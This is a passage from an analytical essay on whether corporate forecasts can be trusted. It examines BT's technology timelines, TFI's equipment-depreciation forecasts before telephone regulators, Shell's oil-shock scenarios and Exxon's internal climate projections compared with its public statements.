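| Telephone-quality speech at 2–4 kilobits a second | 2008 | Quality fell well short | Miss |
| Personal numbering, one number for all of a person's phones | 2009 | Britain tried it, with little uptake | Depends on whether a little-used service counts |
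| Speech dialing, with recognition in the telephone exchange | 2011 | Phones and remote computers did the recognition instead | Depends on whether the location matters |
| Three-dimensional video conferencing | 2023 | Companies had demonstrated it, but it remained experimental | Depends on whether a demonstration counts |

On the same facts, a strict marker would count one of the nine predictions as correct, or 11 percent, and a lenient marker would count six, or 67 percent. Neither figure estimates the success rate for all 200 predictions, because Cerillion chose the nine and lists others that came true, including widespread distance learning. BT also made its claim of 80 to 90 percent about an earlier timeline. But a success rate that can change by 56 points depending on the marking rule means little until someone states the rule.

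The 2005 timeline also contained predictions that are easier to judge. Elon University reprints a selection for the years 2016 to 2025. The predictions that an AI would become a Member of Parliament, that AI would win the right to vote, and that fuel cells would replace the internal-combustion engine did not come true in those years. The prediction that people would start to notice AI as a source of redundancy did. The selection may overrepresent striking predictions, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate either.

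### When someone else does the marking

Ray Kurzweil, a better-known futurist, was a director of engineering at Google. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for a total of 86 percent. The software engineer Dan Luu scored the list of predictions that Diamandis had cited and judged 7 percent correct.

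Leniency about dates explains little of this gap, because the claimed rate would still be 78 percent without the 12 near misses. Most of the gap must come from disagreement over whether the predicted things happened at all. Luu is only one grader and may be a harsh one. But Luu took the futurists from a list on Wikipedia, which left less room to pick easy targets, and the others on the list also did badly where their predictions were clear enough to score. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent right and the business speaker Patrick Dixon got 10 percent.

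Luu also gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 percent, mostly for conservative predictions and for betting against people who had made bad ones. So a high score can mean the predictions were easy to get right. BT's 80 to 90 percent would be more informative if we could compare it with the score of an ordinary engineer who had marked the same predictions as likely or unlikely when the timeline came out.

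Luu says poor predictors seldom examine their errors seriously. Instead, they promote new predictions by picking out a few old ones that came true or vaguely resemble something that did. BT's 2005 announcement did much the same when it used text messages and search engines to introduce a new timeline.

A panel can reduce the influence of any one rater. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, reports that a researcher named Albright had eight experts independently rate 100 old technology forecasts on a five-point scale, from 1 for "Bingo" to 5 for "What?". A forecast counted as accurate only if its average rating was 2 or lower. "Not yet" was a 3, so a forecast that most of the panel thought might still come true did not count. Forecasters rating their own work would be tempted to count it as accurate.

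### What the two companies had at stake

AT&T needed businesses to believe its forecast of a million Picturephones by 1980, because that would give them more reason to rent one in 1970. The forecast was too high, an error that suited the company, but it persuaded few businesses. It may have done more harm inside AT&T, if managers used it to justify spending more on the project.

BT had much less at stake in any single prediction. If robots never sat exams, it would lose no sales, and the prediction had already put its name in the news. It did have a general interest in a future full of holographic television and virtual reality, because both would need fast connections. Telephone companies paid for forecasts of when their own equipment would become obsolete, but BT published its timeline free on the web, and few readers had a reason to check it years later.

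The nine predictions from 1995 suggest that BT's forecasters were also influenced by where they worked. They expected broadband ISDN to carry the new services, exchanges to recognize speech and a single number to reach all of a person's phones. All of these would have kept the telephone network central, but the internet and the devices connected to it took over most of the work. Cochrane and Pearson may well have believed every prediction, because in a telephone company's laboratory it was natural to assume that the telephone network would provide these services.

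## What happens when the forecast itself is worth money?

The largest local telephone companies in the United States used to pay Technology Futures, Inc. (TFI), of Austin, Texas, to forecast how soon their own equipment would be obsolete. They paid through a consortium, the Telecommunications Technology Forecasting Group. *Forecasts Available for Local Exchange Circuit Equipment* (2001), a trade-press notice, lists its members as Bell Canada, BellSouth, Qwest, SBC, Sprint and Verizon.

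The telephone companies sponsored TFI's studies and then cited them to regulators. TFI was not a corporate foresight unit, because its forecasters did not work for these companies, although one forecaster, Ray Hodges, had spent 25 years at the telephone company GTE. TFI's *Depreciation & Valuation*, a page advertising its services, mentions expert testimony in more than 45 jurisdictions.

AT&T's forecast of a million Picturephones could pay off only if many thousands of customers acted on it, but a forecast that copper cable would soon be obsolete could pay off if a few regulators accepted it, because they would then let telephone companies charge more.

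### Why a shorter life meant higher prices

Depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years a company expects to use it. If a company expects $1,000 of cable to last 25 years, it counts $40 a year as a cost, compared with about $67 a year if it expects the cable to last 15. Under cost-of-service regulation, a regulator added up a telephone company's costs, including depreciation, allowed a return on the money invested, and set prices to cover the total. A regulator who believed cable would be obsolete sooner would therefore approve higher prices now.

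The company gets back its $1,000 either way, but it gets the money sooner if the cable's assumed life is shorter. Suppose the regulator also allows a 10 percent return on whatever part of the cost the company has not yet depreciated. In the first year customers pay $140 for the cable if its life is 25 years and $167 if it is 15. In the sixteenth year they pay $80 if the life is 25 years and nothing if it is 15. A company that expects competitors to take many of its customers within 15 years would much rather collect early.

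The companies also had a legitimate worry about depreciation periods that were too long. If the regulator insists on 25 years and the cable is useless after 15, the company still has $400 to recover on cable that earns nothing. *Telecommunications Modernization* (Lawton 1988), a report for state regulators, discussed an alleged $26 billion shortfall of this kind across the industry. Lawton thought regulators had to decide who should pay for modernization, since current customers could end up paying for both the old equipment and its replacement before there was demand for new services.

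Depreciation made up 28 percent of local telephone companies' operating expenses, more than any other item, according to the *1998 Biennial Regulatory Review* (1999), an order by the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates interstate telephone service. How directly depreciation affected prices depended on the form of regulation.

| Rule | When it applied to the large companies | What a shorter life could do |
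|---|---|---|
| Cost-of-service regulation | Until 1990 for interstate charges | Raise prices directly |
| Price caps with profit sharing | 1990 to 1997 | Lower reported profits, so that the company shared less with customers |
| Price caps with a minimum return | Still in force in 1999 | Push the reported return below 10.25 percent, which allowed a price increase |
| Wholesale prices for rivals | After a 1996 law opened local markets | Raise what rivals paid to lease parts of the network |

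By 1999 the link to the companies' own prices had weakened. Commissioner Harold Furchtgott-Roth dissented from the order, arguing that only the minimum-return rule still connected depreciation to prices, and that the FCC should abolish that rule and stop regulating depreciation. The majority thought the danger was still serious. FCC staff estimated that the lives the companies wanted could raise their depreciation expense by 50 percent, which would have pushed the returns of all the largest companies except Ameritech below the 10.25 percent threshold.

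### The curve behind the forecasts

TFI based its forecasts on the Fisher-Pry model, which describes how a new technology replaces an old one:

f / (1 − f) = exp(b(t − t0))

Here f is the new technology's share, t is the year, t0 is the year the share reaches one half, and b sets the speed. The left side is the ratio of new to old, which in this model grows by the same percentage every year. The share follows an S-shaped curve over time.

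The forecast dates are very sensitive to b. At 90 percent replacement the ratio of new to old is 9, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2, so the time from the midpoint to 90 percent is 2.2 divided by b. That is 11 years if b is 0.2 and a little over 7 years if b is 0.3. A forecaster has to estimate b early, when there is little of the new technology to measure.

Lawton reprints a forecast by two TFI forecasters, Lenz and Vanston, that shows how far off a projection from early data can be. They tracked the share of telephone lines connected to computer-controlled switches instead of electromechanical ones. The share was 1.7 percent in 1969, 15.3 percent in 1974 and 80.9 percent in 1985, and they projected that it would reach 99 percent in 1995. Lawton remarked that a forecaster with only the first five years of data might have predicted a much earlier date. In his table, the ratio of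 lines on new switches to lines on old ones grew by about 61 percent a year between 1969 and 1974. At that rate, computer-controlled switches would have served 97 percent of lines by 1985, instead of the actual 81 percent, and 99 percent by 1987.

For this reason Lawton, drawing on Lenz and Vanston's own work, advised regulators to rely on the model only when replacement was between about 10 and 90 percent. He was particularly concerned about analysts who used data from below 10 percent to predict when replacement would reach 99 percent.

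Lawton also warned that advocates would pick whichever measure of change suited them. A forecaster who counts purchases will find faster change than one who counts equipment in use. The share of new cars with disk brakes, for example, rose quickly in the late 1960s and early 1970s, but millions of older cars with drum brakes stayed on the road.

His last objection applied especially to monopolies. An ordinary company that replaces its equipment faster than demand justifies will lose money to more careful competitors. But a regulated telephone company could replace its switches at any pace the regulator approved and recover the cost from customers who had no other provider. The next forecaster would then plot that pace and treat it as the natural speed of technological change.

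### What the regulators decided

In the proceeding that led to the 1999 order, several local companies asked the FCC to adopt TFI's equipment lives, which were much shorter than the FCC's.

| Equipment | FCC range, in years | TFI proposal, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Underground copper cable | 25–30 | 14–20 |
| Buried or aerial copper cable | 20–26 | 14–20 |
| Digital circuit equipment | 11–13 | 6–9 |
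| Digital switches | 12–18 | 9–12 |

The FCC refused. It did cut its minimum for digital switches from 16 years to 12, but it did so because the companies' records showed that they were retiring more of them. For everything else, retirements had held steady or fallen, and the commission found "no evidence" that the wave of replacements TFI forecast had begun or was about to. It also noted that TFI, in the 1997 second edition of its main study, had slowed its forecast for replacing the copper lines nearest to customers and conceded that the industry had not settled on a design for the fiber network that would replace them.

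The long-distance companies AT&T and MCI WorldCom also disputed TFI's analysis. They leased lines from the local companies and would have paid more if the equipment lives were shorter. Their main evidence was the depreciation reserve, the share of the equipment's original cost that a company has already charged to customers. In testimony filed with MCI in Florida, AT&T (1998) reasoned that if equipment is nine years old on average and lasts 27 years, the reserve should be about 33 percent. If equipment is wearing out faster than the regulator assumed, companies will retire it before they have finished depreciating it, and the reserve will fall. But the industry's reserve had risen from 18.7 percent in 1980 to 48.8 percent in 1997.

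This is good evidence that the FCC's lives had not been too long up to then. It is much weaker evidence about the future, because cable that a company will abandon in 2012 does not appear in the retirement records of 1997. TFI's *Comparison of Economic Life Techniques*, a May 1999 study for the consortium, made this point. It tested TFI's approach against the traditional method of extrapolating from past retirements, using two older kinds of switch and the copper cables that had run between telephone exchanges. Tony Flesch of GTE endorsed the study, saying it demonstrated that the traditional method fails when technology rather than wear ends the life of equipment. But newer technology had already displaced all three. A fairer test would have included some equipment that forecasters had expected to disappear but companies kept using.

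State regulators mostly sided with the FCC when they set wholesale prices. *Direct Testimony of Richard B. Lee* (Lee, 2001) quotes several rulings on the testimony that Lawrence Vanston, TFI's president, gave for local telephone companies. Massachusetts found that he had offered no company-specific analysis. West Virginia thought several of his assumptions had "a logical validity" but too little evidence behind them, and Maryland noted that his shortened lives were hard to verify. Hearing examiners in Delaware called the lives too short.

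Lee was AT&T's witness and naturally chose rulings that helped his client. He lists Florida among the states that adopted the federal lives or similar ones, but AT&T's own 1998 testimony reports that Florida had accepted BellSouth's figure of 20 years for fiber cable, compared with the FCC's 25. The FCC, whose count is less open to this suspicion, found 24 states using its lives or similar ones. Some other states had allowed shorter lives as part of a bargain in which the companies promised not to raise their rates.

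### Did the companies believe it?

The companies kept separate accounts for regulators and investors, and the investor accounts are some evidence that the companies were sincere. In the mid-1990s the largest companies wrote off billions of dollars of equipment in their reports to investors and began using shorter equipment lives in those reports too. Managers seldom want to tell shareholders that the company's assets are worth less than previously thought. By April 2000, the two sets of accounts differed by about $28 billion, according to the FCC's *1998 Biennial Regulatory Review* (2000), a follow-up notice. The companies offered to close the gap over five years and promised not to recover the money through higher prices.

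The telephone companies wanted freedom from the FCC's depreciation rules in return. Also, when two estimates are both acceptable in accounts for investors, accountants are supposed to choose the one that makes profits look worse, so the short life given to copper in those accounts may not have been anyone's best guess. Still, if the companies had privately expected copper to last 30 years, they would have had little reason to tell investors otherwise.

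Companies that favor short lives can hire a firm whose method tends to produce them, so the consortium could get what it wanted without TFI skewing its results. The effect on readers is much like that of selective publication, even if the firm reports everything it finds.

### How soon did fiber replace copper?

The 1999 order lists the dates forecast in TFI's 1997 study. Fiber would be used on 98 percent of the traffic routes between telephone exchanges by 2000. By 2015 it would replace the main copper cables leading out of the exchanges, and between 2010 and 2015 it would replace the smaller cables that run on to homes and offices.

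The forecast for the routes between exchanges was broadly right, though the year may have been off. In a 2009 entry, TFI's catalogue *Technology & Telecom Reports* described those routes as almost entirely fiber.

The forecast for the lines to homes was too early. TFI's *New Market Research Report* (2003) acknowledged that there was "very little fiber" in that part of the network. Three years later, the third edition of TFI's *Transforming the Local Exchange Network* forecast that the move to fiber and newer switches would be largely complete between 2015 and 2020, "but probably not much before". In 2018, the eighth edition still recommended lives for copper cable, one of the industry's "legacy assets".

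Both known revisions, in 1997 and 2006, moved the date later, so the earlier forecasts had erred in the direction that suited the sponsors. The error is consistent with bias, but the method alone could also have produced it. When TFI made its 1997 forecast, hardly any homes had fiber, so the forecast lay far outside the range in which Lawton thought the model could be trusted. The economics also differed, because a cable between two exchanges serves thousands of customers and the last stretch of line serves only a few. Success with the first was therefore weak evidence of how soon companies would pay for the second.

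The case for shorter lives was stronger than TFI's dates for fiber suggest. Copper can lose its value while it is still in the ground if customers leave. The local companies' ordinary telephone lines peaked at 181.3 million in 1999, the year of the FCC's order, and fell 10 percent to 162.7 million by the end of 2002. In 2003 TFI forecast that the companies would supply a third fewer lines by 2010. The FCC had been reassured by rising reserves, but it could not have foreseen this loss from them.

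### A longer life for new fiber

In January 2008 TFI changed its advice in the other direction. *Depreciation Lives for New Fiber Optic Cable in the Local Exchange Network*, by Vanston and Hodges, raised the recommended life from 15–20 years to 20–25, but only for new fiber in networks that companies were upgrading for very fast broadband. The two main reasons were that the companies laying the cable already knew they faced competition, and that no technology was in sight that would replace the type of fiber they were using.

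The 2008 revision is weak evidence either way about TFI's independence, because the sponsors, who had spent years arguing for short lives, now had reasons to want longer ones too. The sponsors were now AT&T, Bell Canada, Qwest and Verizon. (SBC had bought its old opponent AT&T in 2005 and taken its name.) AT&T and Verizon were building the networks the report described, and longer lives make a new network look more profitable. Using the midpoints of the two ranges, the yearly cost of $1,000 of fiber falls from $57 to $44. But short lives still helped the companies with property taxes, and in 2006 TFI had said its lives implied that some tax valuations were too high.

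### Internet traffic and connected devices

In the late 1990s MCI WorldCom, which had opposed TFI's forecasts, famously said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which would mean growth of about 12.5-fold a year. Its subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest internet networks. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratory, estimated that traffic was roughly doubling each year. Over three years, WorldCom's rate would multiply traffic nearly 2,000 times, and Odlyzko's about eight times.

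WorldCom's claim described the present, but network planners treated it as a forecast. Telephone companies used money from lenders and shareholders to lay far more long-distance fiber than customers needed, and much of it sat unused after the boom ended. WorldCom sold network capacity, so it gained from the belief that the world would soon run short of it. AT&T, Odlyzko's employer, competed with WorldCom but also sold capacity, so his lower estimate did not obviously help the company. Outsiders could not easily tell which estimate was right, because the companies carrying the traffic kept most of their figures private.

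Ericsson, a Swedish maker of mobile network equipment, forecast in 2010 that 50 billion devices would be connected by 2020. By the mid-2010s it had cut its forecast to fewer than 30 billion, and it deserves credit for publishing the lower number. The original number suited Ericsson's business, because its customers would need more equipment if billions of machines went online.

It is harder to say who acted on Ericsson's forecast of 50 billion connected devices. Other technology companies and their consultants repeated it to promote internet-connected products, but mobile operators decide what equipment to buy mostly from the traffic on their own networks. The FCC could ask TFI's sponsors for their equipment retirement records before letting them raise a price, but nobody who heard Ericsson's number in a sales presentation had a comparable way to test it.

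## Did Shell's scenarios inform the company or defend it?

Ericsson's forecast of 50 billion connected devices had a number and a date, so anyone could see that it had failed. Shell's planners, by contrast, say that their scenarios are not predictions. Yet the scenarios became famous for supposedly preparing Shell for the 1973 oil shock, when Arab producers imposed an embargo on Western countries and the price of crude rose from around $2.50 a barrel to $11 within weeks. Some historians argue that Shell also used the scenarios to protect itself from governments and critics.

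### From one forecast to several worlds

Pierre Wack, a French economist who led Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981, explained in *Scenarios* (1985) how the company's planners came to distrust their computer forecasts. Jimmy Davidson, the head of Group Planning, had brought Wack in to win the attention of the most senior executives (Harvard Business Review, 2013).

Shell's planners took their first two scenarios from a 1967 exercise at Herman Kahn's Hudson Institute. Andersson describes both in *Ghost in a Shell*. In the "Belle Epoque", growth continued, raw materials stayed plentiful, and multinational companies dominated world trade by the end of the century. In the "World of Internal Contradictions", oil-producing countries held back supply, Western governments took control of their oil markets, and the big oil companies declined and died as the coal companies had.

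Wack had meanwhile tried the method at Shell's French company. He combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open up its oil market, to get four scenarios. He decided that these only restated uncertainties managers already knew about. Shell's first full set, in 1971, had the same weakness. Its scenarios were continued growth, a tripling of the tax that producing countries took on each barrel, a weak world economy, and a shift to coal and nuclear power. Senior managers could not see what to do with them.

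The planners solved this by separating what was uncertain from what was "predetermined", meaning events that had already happened but whose effects had not yet arrived. Wack's example was heavy rain on the upper Ganges. Someone who knows about the rain can predict that the flood will reach the foothills within two days and the cities downstream some days later.

Shell's planners expected demand for oil to grow, and they asked which exporting countries would want to meet it. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but could not usefully spend all the money it would earn, so it would do better to leave some of the oil in the ground. Indonesia needed the money but did not have enough oil. The planners found no exporter with both large reserves and a use for the revenue, so they concluded that producers would not pump as much as consumers wanted.

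In September 1972 Wack presented six scenarios to Shell's top managers. Three included a supply disruption around 1975, when the oil companies' price agreement with producing countries was due for renegotiation. The other three avoided a disruption, and the planners had designed them to be hard to believe. One, the "three miracles", required huge discoveries, producers who were happy to drain their reserves, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30 percent for each region. If there were five such regions and their chances were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be about 0.2 percent.

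So Shell's planners were using the scenarios to argue for one conclusion, that a disruption was coming. By 1973 they had dropped the comfortable scenarios, and Wack wrote that "we knew it would happen". The planners kept two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, solely to work out how much Shell would regret preparing too soon.

### How much of the oil shock did they foresee?

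The best check on Wack's story comes from his colleague Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, just after the shock. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) goes through Shell's scenario books one at a time. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) adds evidence from Wack's papers and British government archives. Together with Wack's article, these works show how the company's expectations changed.

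| Date | What people at Shell expected |
|---|---|
| January 1971 | A price of no more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or $3.50 by 1985 |
| October 1971 | A world energy crisis in 10 to 25 years |
| September 1972 | A supply disruption around 1975, in three of six scenarios |
| January 1973 | A sudden change in price and supply before 1980, in three scenarios, with a highest price of $6.15 |
| What happened | An embargo in October 1973 and a price of about $11 |

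The planners were right about both the direction and the cause, which most forecasters were not. The date they gave was two years too late, and their highest price was little more than half the actual price. A manager who had prepared for $6.15 was still much better off than one who had prepared for $2.75.

Forecasters could also reach this conclusion without scenarios. BP predicted in a 1967 study that OPEC would restrict supply, and it also warned the British government. Jefferson says that before he joined Shell he gave its chairman a best guess of $10 to $12, which was closer than anything in the scenario books, though he was recalling this fifty years later.

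Accounts also disagree about the origin of the image that made the scenarios famous, of Shell as a canoeist approaching "the Rapids". Wack places it in 1973, before the embargo. Andersson dates the start of the work to 1971, and strategy+business says Wack came up with the name in 1975. Jefferson says the name first appeared in a scenario book of October 1974 and credits it to another colleague. If he is right, Shell's best-known picture of the coming shock dates from a year after the shock. That would damage the legend more than the planners' record, because the January 1973 book already included a scenario called "Energy Crisis".

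### Did managers act on the scenarios?

At first, the scenarios mostly did not inform Shell's decisions. Wack admitted that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centers acted on the 1972 scenarios. He thought the 1973 set worked far better, but he wrote that the events of that October "made them believers", so the oil embargo was partly responsible for the change.

Shell has made much larger claims. In a 2013 history marking forty years of scenarios, Shell says that the 1973 set brought gains "running into the billions of dollars" because the company sold refineries or decided not to replace them. Testing this would require knowing what Shell would have done without the scenarios, and how its choices compared with those of rivals facing the same prices. Fosbrook calls the connection between the scenarios and Shell's financial success questionable. Turnbull disagrees in part,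 because he found evidence in Wack's papers that the planners' work influenced the company, especially its move into other fuels.

That move is the clearest case of scenarios changing a decision, but the nuclear part of it went badly. Davidson recalled that the work of Ted Newland, another early scenario planner, and his colleagues "resulted directly" in Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. In 1973 Shell bought half of a nuclear business from the American company Gulf. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the business's reactor profitably at realistic prices, and Gulf bought back the stake in 1981. So scenarios led Shell into the same kind of investment that had helped to discredit the old forecasts.

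Jefferson's better examples are less dramatic. In the mid-1970s he persuaded Shell's chemicals planners that a rise in orders came from customers restocking, not from a lasting recovery. In 1981 he used the "Hard Times" scenario to argue successfully against expanding refineries in Europe. In his experience, the scenario team's main effect was to curb unfounded enthusiasm for heavy investment, which was useful to readers who stood to lose money by being wrong.

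But Jefferson also calls Wack and Newland "incorrigible optimists". He writes that they took a new Belle Epoque seriously after 1973, while most of the team found the World of Internal Contradictions more realistic. In March 1976 Jefferson had a hunch that opponents of the Shah of Iran would eventually overthrow him, and only one colleague on the team agreed. The June 1978 scenario book mentioned a possible coup in Saudi Arabia or Iran. The Shah fell a few months later, and a second oil shock followed. Shell's 2013 history lists this shock among the events that the scenarios helped the company anticipate. People tend to remember their own good hunches, but if Jefferson's account is even roughly right, Shell is taking credit for a warning that its senior planners did not heed.

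The people who spread the success story also stood to gain from it, because a method that had foreseen the oil shock was much easier to sell than one that had helped a chemicals division interpret its orders. Wack wrote his 1985 article after retiring, when he was working as a scenario consultant. In 1988 he and two other Shell planners founded the Global Business Network, which sold scenario exercises to large companies. Fosbrook traces much of Wack's reputation to the journalist Art Kleiner, who wrote the first account of him as a corporate heretic and ghostwrote books by two other former Shell planners.

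### An answer to OPEC and the Club of Rome

Andersson thinks the usual question of whether the scenarios worked misses their main purpose. In the early 1970s, two very different groups argued that oil was limited. OPEC said its members were selling something they could never replace, and that the price should reflect this. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with global problems, published *The Limits to Growth*, which warned that economic growth would run into physical limits. Both arguments gave governments a reason to take control of oil.

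According to Andersson, Shell's planners responded with images of a future in which innovation and free markets overcame such limits. They also looked for ways to divide OPEC. Some members had more revenue than they could spend, while others needed all of theirs for development, and Shell hoped to use this difference. The planners encouraged managers to stop dwelling on the concessions they had lost and look for oil outside OPEC.

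Her strongest evidence is a pattern in the scenarios. She finds that from 1967 on, the planners contrasted a harmonious world of markets and multinational companies with a declining world run by the state. Readers who accepted these as the main possibilities would prefer the first without being told to.

Wack's reasoning fits her account in one respect. He insisted that producers would hold back oil "for political reasons" and that there was no real shortage. A company that disliked talk of physical limits would want people to believe this. But it was also true of 1973, when producers cut supply on purpose, so the fact that the belief suited Shell does not show that it was wrong.

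### What Shell told ministers

Turnbull shows that Shell's executives hoped to get milder regulation by warning governments early. The company's planners expected frightened governments to regulate oil companies more tightly. In October 1971 Sir David Barran, chairman of one of Shell's two parent companies, warned Edward Heath, the British prime minister, of the coming crisis.

In a May 1973 report known inside Shell as the "Pink Book", the planners recommended, among other measures, that consuming countries waste less energy, which was an odd thing for an oil company to want. Countries that could manage with less oil would be harder for OPEC to threaten, and their governments would have less reason to nationalize the industry. The planners also argued that governments that held energy prices down would discourage both saving and new supply.

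Shell was unusually well placed to get such ideas into government. Victor Rothschild, its recently retired research director, ran Heath's policy unit, the Central Policy Review Staff. Ian Read, on loan from Shell, wrote the unit's study of energy conservation. In May 1973 the unit gave ministers three scenarios for the oil price, with $9 a barrel as the worst case. Turnbull notes that the prices were similar to those Barran had warned of in 1971 but now appeared as the civil service's own findings. A minister who compared Shell's warning with the unit's report might have thought two independent groups agreed.

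Even so, the Treasury and the Department of Trade and Industry expected oil prices to fall, so a minister who dismissed Shell's warning because the company had an interest in it would have been left with a much worse forecast. Shell's interest is easier to see in the accompanying advice that Britain let markets set its energy prices. An oil shock was likely whether or not Britain did this, so a minister could accept the forecast and still ask for separate evidence for the advice.

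The warning also had less effect than Shell hoped. Heath shelved Rothschild's first briefing because he feared it would confuse ministers. Davidson presented Shell's scenarios in Whitehall in December 1973, when the embargo was already under way, and later recalled that the head of the civil service slept through most of the talk.

### The missing greenhouse report

Andersson looked for signs that Shell had used its scenarios to cast doubt on climate change, as she says other oil companies actively did by other means. She found almost no mention of the effects of burning fossil fuels, so the archive does not show whether Shell tried to dismiss early warnings. She also found no evidence for the suggestion, made by some company historians and management writers, that the main purpose of the scenarios was to make Shell greener.

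Former members of Shell's scenario team gave this collection to Oxford University, and Fosbrook points out that Shell insiders organized and paid for it. If the collection has nothing on a subject, the planners may not have written about it, nobody may have kept the papers, or someone may have left them out.

*The Greenhouse Effect*, a confidential report that Shell circulated in May 1988, is missing from the collection. It accepted that burning fossil fuels could profoundly disturb the climate. It said the industry should help to develop policies but should not "take the whole burden", and it reminded colleagues that Shell had a reputation to protect. Jefferson reports that a first version was finished in November 1985, two and a half years before the wider circulation.

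The report may be absent because Group Planning didn't write it. Andersson attributes it to Group Planning in her text, but her footnotes name a working group of Shell's Environmental Conservation Committee. If the committee wrote it, the planners' papers would not necessarily include a copy. The absence still looks suspicious, because it would be strange if the people Shell employed to look for distant threats had not discussed the report, and the archive does hold Group Planning documents from as late as 1989.

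Jefferson's account suggests that at least some planners discussed climate change. The October 1986 scenario book from Shell's British company had a section on weather and climate. By October 1989 Group Planning had two scenarios, "Global Mercantilism" and "Sustainable World", and in the second, environmental pressure forced industry to restructure. Climate change therefore reached the scenarios a few years after the first internal study.

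Andersson writes that in the 1980s Shell's planners believed the age of cheap fossil fuels was ending and oil companies had to find a new role. Their scenarios caused a rift with management, and from the middle of the decade Shell increasingly treated scenario work as a way to change its corporate culture. Around 1990, when Jefferson was ready to leave his planning job, Shell offered him two posts, and he turned down the one as second-in-command of its international public relations department.

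A rift like this between planners and managers makes published scenarios harder to interpret. The planners may believe what they write, but readers can infer little from that about what the company will do if its managers disagree.

### What can readers hold a scenario to?

Shell now warns readers that its published scenarios are not its strategy or business plan and "do not necessarily reflect the thinking or behaviour of the business". But in its 2013 history, Shell says that scenarios "play a role in most strategic company decisions". Both statements can be true, because managers may read a scenario and then decide against it. Together they let Shell take credit for scenarios that resemble what happened without taking responsibility for those that don't. In the same history, Shell points out that an update published in late 2010 had described conditions that made the Arab uprisings of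 2011 more likely, but adds that scenarios could not have given the exact date.

Readers can still test whatever is the same in every scenario, because it is in effect a forecast. All four of the 1971 scenarios assumed that producing countries would take more tax on each barrel from 1975. In 2008 Shell published two scenarios, "Scramble" and "Blueprints", and said that both reflected three "hard truths", including that energy supply would struggle to keep up with demand. A reader could check that claim against later prices and production, despite the disclaimer.

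Readers can also check whether events fell within the scenarios' range. The 1974 oil price fell outside it. Jefferson judges that events have mostly stayed within the range of Shell's 2008 and 2013 scenarios, but that new technologies have spread at the fast end and climate policy has moved at the slow end. If the next few sets show the same pattern, it will begin to look like a bias. Two sets that cover many of the same years are not enough to establish that.

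A biased choice of scenarios is harder to detect, because the evidence is a scenario that nobody wrote. Wack's French exercise suggests a way to look for one, which is to ask whether the world does well and whether oil companies do well in each scenario, then see which of the four combinations appear. The world and oil companies both prosper in the Belle Epoque and both suffer in the World of Internal Contradictions. Neither of these early scenarios describes a world that thrives because it has moved on from oil, which is the future an oil company would least like governments to imagine.

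This supports Andersson's charge of bias for the early pair, but some later scenarios do not fit her pattern. In November 1989, planners at Shell's British company gave more weight to "Sustainable World", and expected worries about global warming to depress fossil fuel production while governments promoted renewable energy. In "Blueprints", regulation helps bring about the better future, and in "Scramble", the trouble arises because governments put off managing demand until it is too late.

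Shell usually avoids saying which of its scenarios it would prefer, but in 2008 it publicly supported the outcomes of "Blueprints". Readers could then compare that preference with the company's investments and lobbying, but they still could not tell which of the two scenarios Shell's analysts thought more likely.

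## Did oil companies publish what their own analysts expected?

Shell's scenarios seldom show which future its analysts thought most likely. Exxon's internal papers reveal more, because they contain its scientists' estimates, from 1977 onward, of how fast fossil fuels would warm the planet. Readers can now compare those estimates with the temperatures that followed and with what Exxon's executives told the public.

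### What Exxon's scientists projected

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes published the first systematic check of the company's projections. They gathered 32 internal documents from public archives and 72 scientific papers by company researchers. Seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five published papers from 1985 to 2003 contained projections of global temperature over time, along with the carbon dioxide levels they assumed. There were 16 projections in total. Company scientists produced 12 of the projections with their own models, usually together with university researchers, and took the other four from outside research.

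The first test compared the projected warming per decade with the warming observed up to 2019. But a forecaster can understand the climate well and still get the temperature wrong by expecting too much or too little carbon dioxide. The second test therefore compared warming with forcing, the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square meter:

implied response = 3.7 × warming / increase in forcing

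Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts of heating per square metre, so a model that projects 1°C of warming from 2 extra watts per square metre implies 1.85°C for a doubling. A projection passed if uncertainty in the projection and the observations could explain the difference between them.

Ten of the 16 projections passed the first test and 12 passed the second. Some graphs showed several projections, for high, middle and low levels of carbon dioxide. If each graph or table counts once, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 of 12 passed the second. The reported range of 63 to 83 percent comes from these two ways of counting.

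Projections with wide error bars pass such a test more easily, so Supran and colleagues also calculated skill scores. A perfect match scores 100 percent, and a projection no better than assuming zero warming scores 0. The 16 projections averaged 67 percent, compared with 69 percent for 18 academic and government models from the same decades. The forecasts that NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 percent on the first test. One Exxon projection from 1982 scored 82 percent even though it narrowly failed the pass-or-fail test. The earliest projection, which Exxon staff had copied from outside research in 1977, scored below zero on the second test because it predicted far too much warming.

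This is a good record, but the evidence for it is weaker than it would be if the 16 projections were independent. Seven came from one model and four from another, so many of them would have been right or wrong together.

Overall, the errors do not favor the company. An oil company would gain from low warming projections, but the failures went in both directions. On the first test, four of the six were too low and two were too high. On the second, counted by graph, all three were too high. The average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in the independent models.

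Most of the people who produced these numbers were research scientists, not members of a corporate foresight unit. The 1982 projection, however, seems to have come from technology forecasting that Exxon's Corporate Planning Department ran in 1981, and it reached managers in a briefing marked proprietary.

### What executives said instead

Supran and colleagues compared the scientists' work with the company's public statements. Most of the statements they quote come from ExxonMobil, the company formed when Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999.

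| Subject | What company scientists had concluded | What the company said in public |
|---|---|---|
| Climate models | Their models gave about the same warming as academic ones | Chief executive Lee Raymond, 1999: projections rest on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation" |
| When human-caused warming would be detectable | Around 2000, give or take five years | Newspaper advertisement, 2004: "scientific uncertainties continue to limit our ability" to determine the human role |
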